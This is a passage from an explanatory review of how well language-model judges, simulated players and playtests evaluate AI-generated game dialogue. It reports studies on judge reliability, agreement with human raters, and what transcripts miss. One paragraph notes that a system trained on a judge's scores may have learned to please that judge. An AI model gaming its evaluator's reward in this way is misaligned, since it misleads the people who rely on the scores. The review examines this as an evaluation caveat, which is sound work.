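> The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, run through OpenAI's API on 1–2 December 2026 at medium reasoning effort. Its temperature was not adjustable. It scored each reply four times, once for each rubric order, and the four scores were averaged before analysis. The standard deviation of a reply's four scores was 0.3 on average. GPT-4o generated the dialogue at temperature 1, the setting used in the game.

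The dates matter because a provider can update a model under the same name. The standard deviation helps a reader tell whether a gap of 0.2 between two lines is more than noise, and a later team can compare it with their own judge's standard deviation before comparing any scores.

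## How far judges agree with people who read the dialogue

A judge that gives the same dialogue the same score each time may still favour lines that readers dislike. Researchers check for this by having people rate the same dialogue and comparing the two sets of scores. Lu and colleagues did this with a training simulation, which is closer to a suspect's dialogue than most chatbot answers.

### A negotiation with two sets of replies

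A company that makes communication training software supplied the scenario. The player is a customer who wants better terms on a software contract, and the NPC is the supplier. A writer had scripted the supplier's replies. For 23 of these replies, Lu and colleagues generated an alternative with a small Llama 3 model fine-tuned on 90 other high-quality scenarios. They also gave the model the player's next statement, because its reply had to fit between two fixed lines.

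Each of 38 people assessed 11 or 12 of the turns. They first went through the simulation, where they saw both replies in random order at each turn and chose the one that fitted better. Then they rated every reply on the six qualities from Mehri and Eskenazi's metric. A majority chose the scripted reply in 20 of the 23 turns, but the share who chose the generated reply ranged from 5% to 68% across turns.

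It was lowest at turn 12, where the customer asks for compensation. The scripted supplier offers a free consultant for two weeks. The generated one replies: "You have to see it my way, too. We can't give discounts." In the next line, the player thanks the supplier for a suggestion that only the scripted reply contains. The fixed script therefore disadvantages generated replies for any reader who considers the next line.

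In Lu and colleagues' regression, the scripted replies gained about 0.027 points a turn on the five-point scale for overall quality, or 0.6 points over the whole conversation, while the generated replies lost about 0.04 points in total. This suggests that the gap widened mainly because the scripted replies improved, although Lu and colleagues conclude that the generated replies got worse as the conversation went on.

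### What six scored examples changed

Four judges then scored the same replies. Three were small open models, and the best was Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows how its scores for overall quality correlated with the readers' ratings (Pearson), depending on how many scored examples the prompt contained:

| Examples in the prompt | All replies | Scripted replies | Generated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
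| None | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| First three turns | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Three random | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| First six turns | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Six random | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

Without examples, Gemini could tell better scripted replies from worse ones, but it couldn't do this for generated replies, which are the kind a developer needs to check. Giving it six random examples seemed to fix this, though its agreement with people on the scripted replies fell.

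The improvement was also mostly limited to overall quality. When the judge was given six random examples, its scores for the generated replies had a correlation with human ratings of 0.28 for interest, 0.14 for use of background knowledge, 0.12 for fit with the conversation and 0.06 for naturalness. A developer could use such a judge to find weak lines but not to identify what is wrong with them.

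The random examples came from the same 23 turns used for the test. Lu and colleagues do not say whether they excluded the example turns when calculating the correlations. If they didn't, the judge had some of the answers in its prompt. In the worst case, it could have copied the readers' scores for six of the 23 generated replies. If its scores for the other 17 were unrelated to the readers' scores but had the same average and spread, the correlation would be about 6/23 = 0.26. To reach 0.66, it would need a correlation of about 0.54 on those 17. Leakage therefore can't explain the whole result, but it could explain a good part of the improvement.

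The sample is also only 23 replies, so the 95% interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.34 to 0.84. Lu and colleagues chose the best prompt by its results on these same turns, which tends to make that prompt look better than it is. They then used it in three other scenarios (motivational interviewing, selling and consulting) but collected no human ratings there. A team that copies the method should take its examples from one scene and measure agreement on another.

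The pairwise test avoids the problem because its prompt contained no examples. Gemini compared the two replies at each turn 50 times, in random order and at a temperature of 1.2, which made its verdicts vary. The share of verdicts for the generated reply correlated at 0.66 with the share of readers who preferred it. This is better evidence that the judge can distinguish generated lines that work from those that fail. But a correlation doesn't show whether the judge chose generated replies as often as the readers did, and 50 verdicts from one model are not equivalent to verdicts from 50 people.

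### Can a judge tell who is speaking?

In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge can't assess how well a character is played unless it can work out who is speaking. In their benchmark, the judge reads two lines of dialogue with only the first speaker named, and has to identify the second speaker from four or five candidates with written profiles. The dialogue comes from English novels, Chinese screenplays and videos in which experts explain a topic to people at five levels of knowledge.

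In one example, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and the reply addresses Harry by name. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the speaker because the tone seemed too measured for Ron. Across the benchmark, an earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model, with 68.8% correct, while GPT-4o scored 40.9%. Twenty people, all undergraduates or doctoral students, averaged 90.8%.

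The models and the people answered different sets of questions, however. Zhou and colleagues began with more than 110,000 questions and discarded those where Qwen-max gave the right answer more than 50% confidence. The models' scores cover the remaining 28,565. The people answered 50 questions that another model, DeepSeek-R1, had got wrong with high confidence.

Zhou and colleagues consider this a conservative comparison because people did well on items that were hard for a model. But an item that misleads a model may be easy for a person, like the one about Harry and Ron. Items that are ambiguous for everyone would rarely enter the sample, because the model's confidence would tend to be low. People might therefore score below 90.8% on the full benchmark.

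The human figure also comes almost entirely from novels, which supplied 45 of the 50 items. On the three screenplay items, people were right 60% of the time, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on all the screenplay items. Three items are too few to show that people and models are equal on screenplays. Some items also contain errors. One printed example lists "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as separate candidates, and another marks Tywin Lannister as the right answer although the explanation identifies Tyrion.

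Zhou and colleagues did not test their premise by checking whether judges that identify speakers well also agree better with human ratings. A rough check is possible because four of their models also appear in *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of 21 judges. It measured each judge's agreement (Cohen's kappa) with human preferences on MT-Bench and with objectively correct answers on a benchmark called JudgeBench:

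| Judge | Speakers identified | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2% | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.0% | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Judges that identified more speakers did better on questions with a correct answer, but no better at matching people's preferences. This is limited evidence, since it covers only four models and only part of MT-Bench is role-play, but it suggests that *PersonaEval* measures reasoning more than taste in dialogue. Its own results are consistent with this. QwQ-32B, which was trained in reasoning, identified 54.0% of speakers, compared with 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. Two models that ByteDance had fine-tuned for role-play did worse than the models they were based on.

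The prompt says whose line it is, so a judge rarely has to guess the speaker. The judge still has to notice when a line could belong to anyone, because that separates a 3 from a 4 on the relevance scale for suspects.

The newest models in the benchmark date from mid-2025, so 68.8% is not a reliable estimate for current judges. A developer can run a small version of the test by removing the names from 30 lines spoken by Sarah, Mark and the Interviewer and asking the judge who said each one. It's worth giving the same test to two colleagues, because if they can't tell the characters apart either, the problem is in the writing.

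### Why agreement needs a human baseline

Whether a judge's level of agreement with people is good depends on how far people agree with each other. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) measured both in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*. A simulated customer with a set personality booked a hotel or restaurant through a chatbot. Two judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, read pairs of these conversations and decided which one the customer would have found more satisfying. Two people then judged each of 175 pairs by the same criteria.

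| Verdicts counted | Judge and person agree | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| All | 59.0% | 47.4% |
| Without ties | 76.3% | 65.1% |

The 59.0% agreement is low, but two people agreed with each other even less often, so the task leaves a lot of room for opinion. Ties also lowered the figure. People declared a tie in 22% of their verdicts, while GPT-5-mini did so on 7.4% of pairs and Gemma 4 on 0.6%. A judge that never declares a tie can match at most 78% of these verdicts.

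A judge needs no special insight to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that one conversation in each pair is generally preferred, and that each person independently picks it 77.5% of the time. Two people then agree in 0.775² + 0.225² = 65% of cases, as they did in the study. A judge that always picks that conversation agrees with a person 77.5% of the time.

By this model, the judges' 76.3% agreement with people is almost perfect. But the model is too simple, because it treats every pair as equally hard. When the two judges gave the same verdict, as they did on 74% of pairs, agreement with people rose to 83.2%, so some pairs must have been much easier than others. The customer was also simulated, so both the people and the judges were guessing how someone else would feel.

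### What a pooled label hides

Most studies collect several ratings for each text and combine them into one, usually the average or the median. Suppose five readers score Sarah's lie about her keycard 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4. The median is 4, so a judge that gives the line a 4 agrees perfectly with the combined rating, while a judge that gives it a 2 is counted as wrong, even though two of the five readers also thought the line was weak and gave it a 2.

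Pooling ratings can also make a judge look better than people. The median smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to match than any one person's rating. If researchers compare the judge with the median but compare people only with each other, the judge has an advantage. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) removes this advantage by comparing each person's ratings with the median of the other raters' ratings.

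Their data come from software engineering, where people rate texts about computer code. In one set, six volunteers scored how well 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change, explained the reason for the change. On half of the messages, the volunteers' scores differed by at least two points. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for this contested half and for the whole set:

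| Comparison | Contested messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 with the median of all six | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| One person with the median of the other five | 0.57 | 0.78 |

In the last row, which is the fairer comparison, people are slightly ahead of GPT-4 over all messages, and GPT-4's lead on contested messages is too small to be statistically significant. GPT-4 looks like a better judge than people in the first two rows, but those comparisons are less fair.

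Selecting texts on which the raters disagreed also skews the comparison. Those raters are bound to show low agreement on the selected texts, so a scorer who played no part in the selection will look better. On summaries of code that three raters had all scored differently for content, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat the human baseline by 0.43. He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place and used the other two raters to select the contested summaries. That person also appeared to beat the other raters, by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for the other.

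Newer models did not clearly improve on the older judges. When judging how well summaries of Java code covered its content, Claude Opus 4.8 reached an agreement with people of 0.59, GPT-5.5 0.52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.49, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.84 for a held-out person. Across nine such comparisons, none of the three beat the older judge in more than four. He and colleagues reused prompts written for the older models, which may have lowered the newer models' results, and code summaries are very different from dialogue. But a team can't assume that a more capable model will agree more closely with its readers.

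Discarding difficult cases hides disagreement too. In *CPO*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three graduate students compare role-play conversations and choose a winner or declare a tie, then excluded any comparison on which all three gave different verdicts. Any agreement figure calculated after such an exclusion covers only the cases that people found easier to settle.

For Sarah's lines, a team can avoid most of these problems by keeping every individual rating and reporting how many lines readers disagreed on. The held-out comparison needs at least four raters to work properly. With three, leaving one out leaves only two ratings to pool, which does little to smooth out differences between individual raters.

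### Twenty-one judges and a low ceiling

Norman and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, collecting about 541,000 verdicts at temperature 0 in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges matched the human verdict in 79% to 85% of cases, but their kappa values were only 0.38 to 0.51.

Norman and colleagues treat 85% agreement as equivalent to a kappa of 0.48 and attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three possible verdicts and a chance rate of one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/0.67 = 0.78, while a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to only 65% agreement. The rest of the gap probably arises because the percentages leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa includes them. GPT-4's agreement in Zheng and colleagues' study fell in the same way when they counted ties and inconsistent verdicts. The practical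 advice still holds, because a figure of 85% omits many of the hardest cases.

The kappa values also look less disappointing when compared with agreement between people. By that stricter count, people in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed with each other in 63% of cases, a kappa of about 0.45. The 21 judges' kappas are spread around that value. The human verdicts are so noisy that they create a ceiling effect, which leaves a better judge little room to score higher.

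The ceiling makes very different judges look alike. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 had kappas of 0.47 and 0.49 on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, where each question has a correct answer, their kappas were 0.28 and 0.88. Llama ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

The choice of benchmark should depend on the scale the judge will use. Whether a line contradicts the case file is a question of fact, so JudgeBench is the better benchmark for a judge that uses the hallucination scale in *The Interview*. It is a poor guide to whether a judge can tell that a line sounds natural.

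The study also confirms on a larger scale that a repeatable judge can still be biased. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the strongest position bias. It favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 was also repeatable, with a reliability of 0.958, but had almost no position bias.

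Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any judge, but Ansari and colleagues found that longer medical answers ranked clearly higher. The two studies used different tasks and formats, and Norman and colleagues warn against applying their result to other rubrics, so a game developer still has reason to test how a judge scores padded lines.

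They recommend that anyone planning to use a judge report kappa alongside the percentage, test each pair in both orders, and use at least three runs and at least two benchmarks. They do not include a human baseline, although their MT-Bench results are hard to interpret without one.

### When nearly every line scores well

In the negotiation study, Gemini gave every reply full marks for being understandable, and the readers rarely disagreed. Gemini was probably right, but Lu and colleagues could not calculate a correlation with the readers' scores because Gemini's never varied.

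A milder form of the problem appears whenever the lines are similar in quality. Suppose the judge's score equals the readers' average plus random error. If the readers' averages have a standard deviation of σ and the error has a standard deviation of e, the correlation is:

r = σ / √(σ² + e²)

When e is 0.5 and the lines range from good to terrible, so that σ is 1, the correlation is 0.89. If the developer fixes the terrible lines and σ falls to 0.3, the correlation drops to 0.51. The judge's error is the same, but the lines are now closer in quality and harder to tell apart. A correlation measured on a benchmark with very uneven replies will therefore overstate how well the judge can separate lines from a polished game.

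Ye and colleagues argue that role-play replies often differ only subtly in tone or intent, and that judges scoring them one at a time give unstable scores within a narrow range. Scoring replies in groups, so that the judge can compare them, improved agreement with people by up to 20%. The replies then need shuffling, because putting them in the same prompt brings back position bias.

### One line or a whole system

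An editor needs the judge to be right about a particular line, while a developer choosing between two prompts only needs the average scores to be right. A short calculation shows how much these standards can differ.

Suppose a researcher compares several dialogue systems. Let S be the variance of quality between systems, W the variance between lines from the same system, and r the correlation between judge and readers on those lines. If the judge has no bias for or against any system, and each system supplies n lines, the correlation between the systems' average scores is:

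R = (S + rW/n) / (S + W/n)

With a poor judge (r = 0.3), standard deviations of 0.8 between lines and 0.2 between systems give these results:

| Lines per system | Correlation between system averages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 0.85 |
| 240 | 0.96 |

A paper that reports a correlation of 0.96 between systems may therefore have used a judge that is almost useless to an editor.

Two judges can also disagree on scores but agree on the differences between them. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues had Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini score how well the chatbot adapted to each customer's personality. Gemma gave much lower scores, and the two judges' scores for the same combinations of model, task and trait correlated at only 0.15. But the judges largely agreed on which personality traits benefited most when the chatbot was told the customer's trait (a correlation of 0.92). Subtracting one condition's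 score from another's removed much of what was specific to each judge, which is also why it is safer to compare designs by the difference in their scores.

The most encouraging result for single role-play replies comes from *From Facts to Insights* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.1 scored replies from 1 to 5 on information, logic, consistency with the character and appeal. In a check on 200 questions, its scores correlated with those of two people at 0.82 and 0.84, nearly as high as the 0.88 correlation between the two people's own scores. Each question had an intended answer, which probably made quality easier to agree on than it would be in an open interrogation.

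The same paper reports over 99% agreement between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, but this figure compares only the average scores they gave each system. Two judges could disagree about every reply and still give the same average. A similar calculation would show about 90% agreement between the paper's weakest and strongest systems, because their averages differ by only about a tenth. Both judges ranked the three systems they scored in the same order, which is more informative. However, GPT-5.1's scores were also the reward used to train the best system, so it may have learned to score well with GPT-5.1 in particular.

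Scoring more lines can't correct a judge's bias towards one system. If a judge adds 0.3 points to every line from one system, because of that system's formatting or because its style resembles the judge's own, the error is still 0.3 points after 10,000 lines. This can happen even when the judge ranks the lines within each system perfectly.

A correlation between systems doesn't help detect such a bias when there are only two designs, as in the second study of *The Interview*. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the correlation is 1 or −1 unless the averages tie. The team needs readers to rate lines from both designs without knowing which is which, and can then compare the gap in the readers' scores with the gap in the judge's. If readers score the new design 0.2 points higher than the other and the judge scores it 0.3 points lower, the two gaps differ by half a point. Before attributing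 that difference to bias in the judge, the team should check that it is larger than the chance variation in a sample of that size.

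## What playtesting measures that a judge does not see

The agreement studies compared judges with people who read dialogue, but the audience for a game is people who play it. Playtesting means having people play the game and recording what they do, say and report. A playtest of *The Interview* could produce four kinds of data:

| Data | How the team gets it | What it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The game logs every question, pause and button press | A player asks Sarah about her keycard four times |
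| Think-aloud speech | Players say what they are thinking as they play | "I don't think she heard me" |
| Questionnaire | Players rate statements afterwards | A 2 out of 5 for "Sarah responded to what I asked" |
| Interview | A researcher asks about particular moments | The player took Sarah's lie for a bug |

Thinking aloud is awkward in a voice game because players can't comment on a question while they are asking it. The team can instead play back a recording afterwards and ask players for their comments.

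Asking players about a game and logging how they play it can lead to different designs. *Beyond Asking* (2026) had 12 people play a fixed level and fill in a questionnaire about it, then built two new levels for each person, one from the questionnaire and one from the log of the same session. A language model estimated each player's ability from the logs of all three levels. Every player's estimate was higher on the level built from the log than on the fixed level, while on the level built from the questionnaire some players' estimates rose and others' fell. The estimates came from a model, so they don't show which level the players enjoyed more.

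### Readers, players and simulated players

A rater reads a finished conversation in which someone else chose the questions. The rater usually has the case file and doesn't have to wait for replies. When Sarah claims that she lent Mark her card on Monday, the rater can see that she is lying and that the lie helps her.

A player produces half of the conversation and doesn't have the case file, so to them the claim about the card is something to check. If nothing in the game can confirm or disprove it, the player may get stuck, however well the line reads.

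A simulated player is a language model prompted to play or review a game as a person would. It can ask Sarah questions, so it also produces the player's half of the conversation. But if it reports that the interrogation was tense, that is a prediction of how people would react, and the developer has to compare it with real players' reports to know whether it is right.

A judge that scores transcripts is in the same position as the rater, so the argument for using it in place of a playtest needs an extra step.

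### The argument for substitution

The argument runs as follows:

1. Judge scores track raters' scores.
2. Raters' scores track players' experience.
3. So judge scores can replace playtests.

A judge's scores can agree with readers' ratings to some extent and still not track players' experience. In the negotiation study, the best judge's scores for generated replies correlated with readers' ratings at 0.66. Researchers rarely measure how well readers' ratings correlate with players' experience, so suppose that correlation is 0.5. Together, these two correlations set only loose limits on the correlation between the judge's scores and players' experience. With r₁ = 0.66 and r₂ = 0.5, the limits are r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) = 0.33 ± 0.65, so that correlation can lie anywhere from −0.32 to 0.98.

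If the judge and the players have nothing in common beyond what the raters' scores capture, the correlation between judge and players is the product of the other two correlations, 0.33. For normally distributed scores, the judge would then pick the line that players prefer in 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The figure would be 40% and 94% at the two ends of the range. The correlation between judge and players is guaranteed to be positive only if the squares of the other two add up to more than 1. If the judge correlates with the raters at 0.66, the raters would have to correlate with players at more than 0.75.

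The judge's scores can correlate negatively with players' enjoyment even under ordinary assumptions. Suppose raters value thorough answers and a strong character voice equally, and the two qualities are uncorrelated across lines. The judge rewards only thoroughness. Players like the voice, but they dislike thoroughness a fifth as strongly because they have to sit through the long lines. The judge then correlates with the raters at 0.71, and the raters correlate with the players at 0.55, but the judge correlates with the players at −0.20. The judge therefore tends to favour the lines that players like less, even though the other two correlations are positive.

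In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested both whether a judge agrees with human raters and whether its scores predict users' opinions, though with chatbots instead of games. Each of 162 people worked with one of six models on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to go with a job application and inventing funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the finished work. On a sample, its scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.30, about the same as the raters' correlation with one another, so by the usual standard it judged as well as a person. But its scores did not predict how users' opinions of their model changed during the session. The standardised coefficients were −0.01 for how useful and easy to use the model seemed and 0.11 for how intelligent it seemed, neither distinguishable from zero.

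The test isn't conclusive. Noisy scores weaken any correlation, and agreement of 0.30 means these scores were very noisy. With 162 people, the second result is also consistent with a true correlation of up to about 0.26. In addition, the users were rating the model, while GPT-5 was rating what they had made with it. The scores still contained some information, because they rose clearly with the model's capability (a coefficient of 0.44). The judge detected a difference in quality that had little to do with how the users' opinions changed.

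### Players of *Disco Elysium* disagree about a gun

The second premise assumes that a line has a quality that readers and players would both recognise. *A Framework for Exploring Player Perceptions of LLM-Generated Dialogue* (Akoury, Yang and Iyyer, 2023), an early study of players, gives reasons to doubt this. It used *Disco Elysium*, a detective game with about 1.1 million words of dialogue. GPT-4 wrote alternatives to some of the lines that the player's detective can say. Twenty-eight fans, who had all finished the game at least once and had played it for 83 hours on average, worked through a late scene in a web version of the game's dialogue system. At some points they had to choose between the original line and GPT-4's line, without being told which was which. They gave a reason, read the next line of the scene and could then change their minds.

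The players chose the original line in 702 of 1,158 judgements, or 61%. That figure describes a model from 2023 and has no bearing on what current models can write, but the players' reasons are still informative. At one point, a suspect's gun is lying in the sand. The original option is to pick it up, and GPT-4's option was "Mind if I examine your gun, Mr. Dros?" One player rejected GPT-4's line because the suspect had thrown the gun away, so there was no point in asking permission. Another chose it for that very reason, wanting the detective to be passive-aggressive. Both ticked "feels more appropriate" as their reason.

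A rater who saw the two lines in a spreadsheet would not have played the detective, so they couldn't judge which line fit their own version of the character. Averaging many ratings wouldn't help either, because the better line depends on who is playing. The questionnaire alone was also not enough, since both players ticked the same box and only their written comments showed that they meant opposite things.

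Some players changed their choice after seeing the next line of the conversation. They ticked 71 reasons for switching from GPT-4's line to the original and 14 for switching the other way. The most common reason was that the line now seemed illogical, and for 32% of the GPT-4 lines, at least one player said this. The comparison favored the original because the next line had been written to follow it, as in the negotiation study. But a developer who adds generated lines to a fixed script will have the same problem, and a judge that scores each line without the next one will not detect it.

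Akoury and colleagues wanted people to judge lines within a conversation because they thought that rating isolated lines would not capture the effect on players. The fans in their study were still only partly in a player's position, because they chose what to say but couldn't walk around or look for evidence, and they already knew how the story ended.

### Four ways to talk to the same characters

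*Talking to NPCs* (Rimer, Ploug and colleagues, 2025) describes *Quest of Aivengarde*, a role-playing game built for experiments on dialogue. The story and challenges stay the same while the dialogue system changes. The first of the four systems is an ordinary tree of prewritten options. In the second, a language model rephrases the written lines. The third is a hybrid. In the fourth, players can say anything and the model generates the whole reply.

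Ploug, Rimer and colleagues (2025) collected game logs and questionnaires from 64 people for *Open-Ended NPC Dialogue Favors Casual Players*. The open-ended system led to significantly longer conversations and higher overall engagement, particularly among casual players, and players described its dialogue as immersive and natural. *Quest of Aivengarde* (2026) reaches the same conclusions, but it also has 64 participants and builds on the pilot. The two papers may therefore describe the same people, so the second shouldn't count as a replication of the first. If each person played only one version, there were about 16 people per system, and splitting those into casual and experienced players leaves very small groups.

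A transcript can't provide results such as the difference between casual and experienced players. Suppose a judge gives the open-ended dialogue 3.4 and the prewritten dialogue 3.2. Even if those scores are right for the lines, the team still wouldn't know that half its players want to chat with the blacksmith and the other half want to get the quest and leave.

Longer conversations are also ambiguous on their own. In the acronym task of Morabito and colleagues, the people who sent the most messages were those told that their model was better than it was. Their messages were short and came quickly, which suggests that they kept asking for something the model wasn't delivering. A player who questions Sarah for ten minutes may be fascinated or may be failing to get an answer. The *Aivengarde* questionnaires make fascination the more likely explanation in that game, which is a good reason to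 collect questionnaires as well as conversation lengths.

A larger study found less enthusiasm. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*, had 130 people organise a campus festival in a game with seven tasks. Half of them chose from preset options and got scripted replies. The other half typed whatever they liked to characters run by GPT-4.1-mini. After the game, the average ratings were:

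| What players rated | Scripted characters | Language-model characters |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of expressing themselves | 3.60 | 4.75 |
| Uncertainty about responses | 3.46 | 4.17 |
| Autonomy | 5.07 | 5.74 |
| Usability | 6.10 | 5.41 |
| Trust | 5.85 | 5.47 |
| Overall experience | 5.82 | 5.65 |

Every difference except the last was statistically significant. Players felt freer with the language-model characters, but they found the game harder to use and trusted the characters less. These effects seem to have cancelled out. The result for overall experience is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a very small gain.

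A judge that read the conversations would not have seen how much effort players put into their side of them. That effort was only partly due to the language model, because the two versions also differed in how players entered their questions. Hsu and colleagues point out that typing a sentence takes more thought than choosing one. A developer who wants open-ended characters has to accept this extra effort anyway, since such characters are of little use if players can't ask open-ended questions.

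In one task, which resembled *The Interview*, players had to question characters to work out where a missing key was. In both groups, more players called this moment confusing than any other, usually because there was too much information to organise. Among those who typed their questions, nine named the task as the best suited to free conversation and 13 as the least suited, compared with 17 and two for daily chat. A detective game with generated suspects may therefore need a notebook or a list of open questions more than it needs better dialogue. Scores for relevance or consistency would not reveal that need.

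Results from the two games differ on who benefits. Among the 65 people who met the language-model characters, Hsu and colleagues found no reliable link between how often someone played games and how much they enjoyed this one. The sample was small and included few people who rarely played games, so the finding doesn't refute the *Aivengarde* result, but it gives a team reason not to assume that its casual players will like open-ended dialogue.

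### What the transcript leaves out

A judge reading a transcript can't tell whether Sarah replied at once or after a long silence. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers on game characters and similar agents. Of these, 32 treated speed as a concern, but only seven gave measurements. With GPT-4 or GPT-4o running on a remote server, responses took between 2.6 and 15 seconds. In the game with the 15-second delay, 40% of participants complained about waiting. Newer models may answer faster, or more slowly if they reason first.

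Delay can reverse a comparison between two prompts. Suppose a longer prompt with an extra checking step raises the judge's average score from 3.1 to 3.3, but also raises the delay before each reply from two seconds to six. Over 40 questions, the player spends an extra 160 seconds waiting for suspects to speak. Players may well prefer the shorter prompt despite its lower score. The team can measure the delay without a judge, using timestamps in a log, but the log doesn't show how much delay players will put up with in this game.

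Speech recognition errors are harder to notice because they change the transcript itself. Suppose a player asks Sarah, a suspect, "Were you there at nine forty?" and the software transcribes it as "Were you there at nine for tea?" Sarah replies that she doesn't drink tea. Her answer fits the question in the log and could earn a 3 for relevance, but it makes no sense to the player. If someone corrects the log to match the recording, the judge gives the line a 2, which counts the software's error against the character. Only a person who compares the audio with the text, or asks the player, will find the real cause. In Figueiredo and Elumeze's playtest, technical breakdowns mattered more to the players than the difference between the prompts.

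Players also change how they play as they learn the game. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) follows people and language-model agents through repeated games and records which habits disappear and which strategies replace them. In *The Interview*, a player who discovers in the first interrogation that "we believe you" makes a suspect cooperative may open every later interrogation with that line. Each of the suspect's replies can still deserve a 4 when judged by itself, but the mystery no longer works. A single playtest session could also miss this, so the team would need to invite some players back.

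Returning players pose another problem because they remember earlier conversations. Mian and colleagues report that none of the systems they reviewed keeps a character coherent across many sessions. If Sarah greets a player as a stranger on the second evening, a judge that receives only that evening's transcript has no evidence of the mistake.

### Testing simulated players against real ones

If a judge falls short because it only reads the dialogue, one remedy is to have a model play the game. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and the results depend heavily on what they asked the model to predict.

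The largest comparison with real opinions is *MeepleLM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model on 150,000 player reviews of board games and then had it review 207 games that were not in its training data. The model wrote 100 reviews of each game from the rulebook, taking on five types of player in the same proportions as the real reviewers. The correlation (Kendall's tau) between the games' rankings by simulated and real rating was 0.28 for the trained model and 0.26 for GPT-5.1. Ignoring ties, both models put two games in the right order about 64% of the time. The games were chosen to cover the whole range from loved to disliked, so this was not a test of fine distinctions.

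GPT-5.1 also rated most games near the average and missed the disagreements between players. Real players of the word game *Unspeakable Words* ranged from party lovers, who gave it 6.9 on average, to strategists, who gave it 2.9. The trained model reproduced this spread much better. Both models predicted what people would say fairly well, although neither based its reviews on real or simulated play. By another model's count, the trained model's reviews contained 70% of the distinct opinions in the real ones, and GPT-5.1's contained 63%. A designer could reasonably use such reviews to anticipate complaints, but not to decide which of two games people will prefer.

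Other studies hold the simulation to an easier standard. *Free Lunch for User Experience* (2025) reports up to 82.5% alignment between the behavior of model-driven players and their assigned personality profiles. This shows that a model told to be impatient acts impatiently, but not that it acts as impatient people do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists many ways researchers have compared simulated participants with real ones, such as matching average answers, correlating ratings or asking people whether a person wrote a text. A simulation can pass one of these tests and fail another, as GPT-5.1 did when it ranked board games about as well as the trained model but got the spread of opinion wrong.

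Simulated players may also be too cooperative. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which models reproduced the overall pattern of human choices in economic games about trust and fairness. But the results depended on the prompt, and some studies found the models more cooperative and altruistic than people. In an interrogation, a cooperative player might accept Sarah's story about the card. The team would conclude that her lies are convincing, when a real player would have gone straight to Mark to check.

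### Agreement between models is not agreement with players

In *PREFER*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models play 91 card games against opponents that moved at random, then rate the recorded games. They used four models' ratings to sort the games into high, middling and low groups, and asked the fifth model to order pairs of games from neighbouring groups. It agreed with the others on 78% to 96% of pairs, depending on the model. This agreement is high, but the models may share the same blind spots.

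Klondike, the solitaire that came with Windows for decades, was among the five lowest-rated of the 91 games, and so was bingo. People play both games for reasons that hardly show in a list of moves, such as company, habit or having something to do while on the phone. Their popularity doesn't prove that they are good games, though, and a record of one model's lost game of solitaire may be dull.

The judges also disagreed sharply about individual recordings. After one model won a game of Authors 13–0, GLM gave the experience a 7 because progress was smooth, and Qwen gave it a 2 because there was no challenge. Some players might agree with GLM and others with Qwen, but adding a sixth model would not show how many players hold each view.

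The same caution applies when simulated players approve of a change. Chai and colleagues revised card games to suit five types of simulated player, and the average rating these players gave rose from 2.93 to 3.33. This shows that the method can satisfy simulated players, but it would take a separate experiment to find out whether it satisfies people.

### Where automated play works

Models do much better at judging whether a game functions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, had a GPT-5.5 agent play 200 browser games with mouse and keyboard and check a list of expected behaviours, such as whether enemies move towards the player. The agent agreed with human testers on 87.9% of the items (kappa 0.66), and two human testers agreed with each other on 91.4% (kappa 0.68), so the agent was almost as reliable as a second person.

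The argument for replacing human playtesters with an agent is much stronger for finding bugs, because a door that doesn't open is broken for everyone. An agent could play *The Interview* a hundred times overnight and report whether every clue can be found, whether the confession ever becomes available too early and whether any question makes a suspect stop responding. A transcript judge would miss most of these faults because they concern what the game does between lines of dialogue, and ten human players might never ask the sequence of questions that triggers them.

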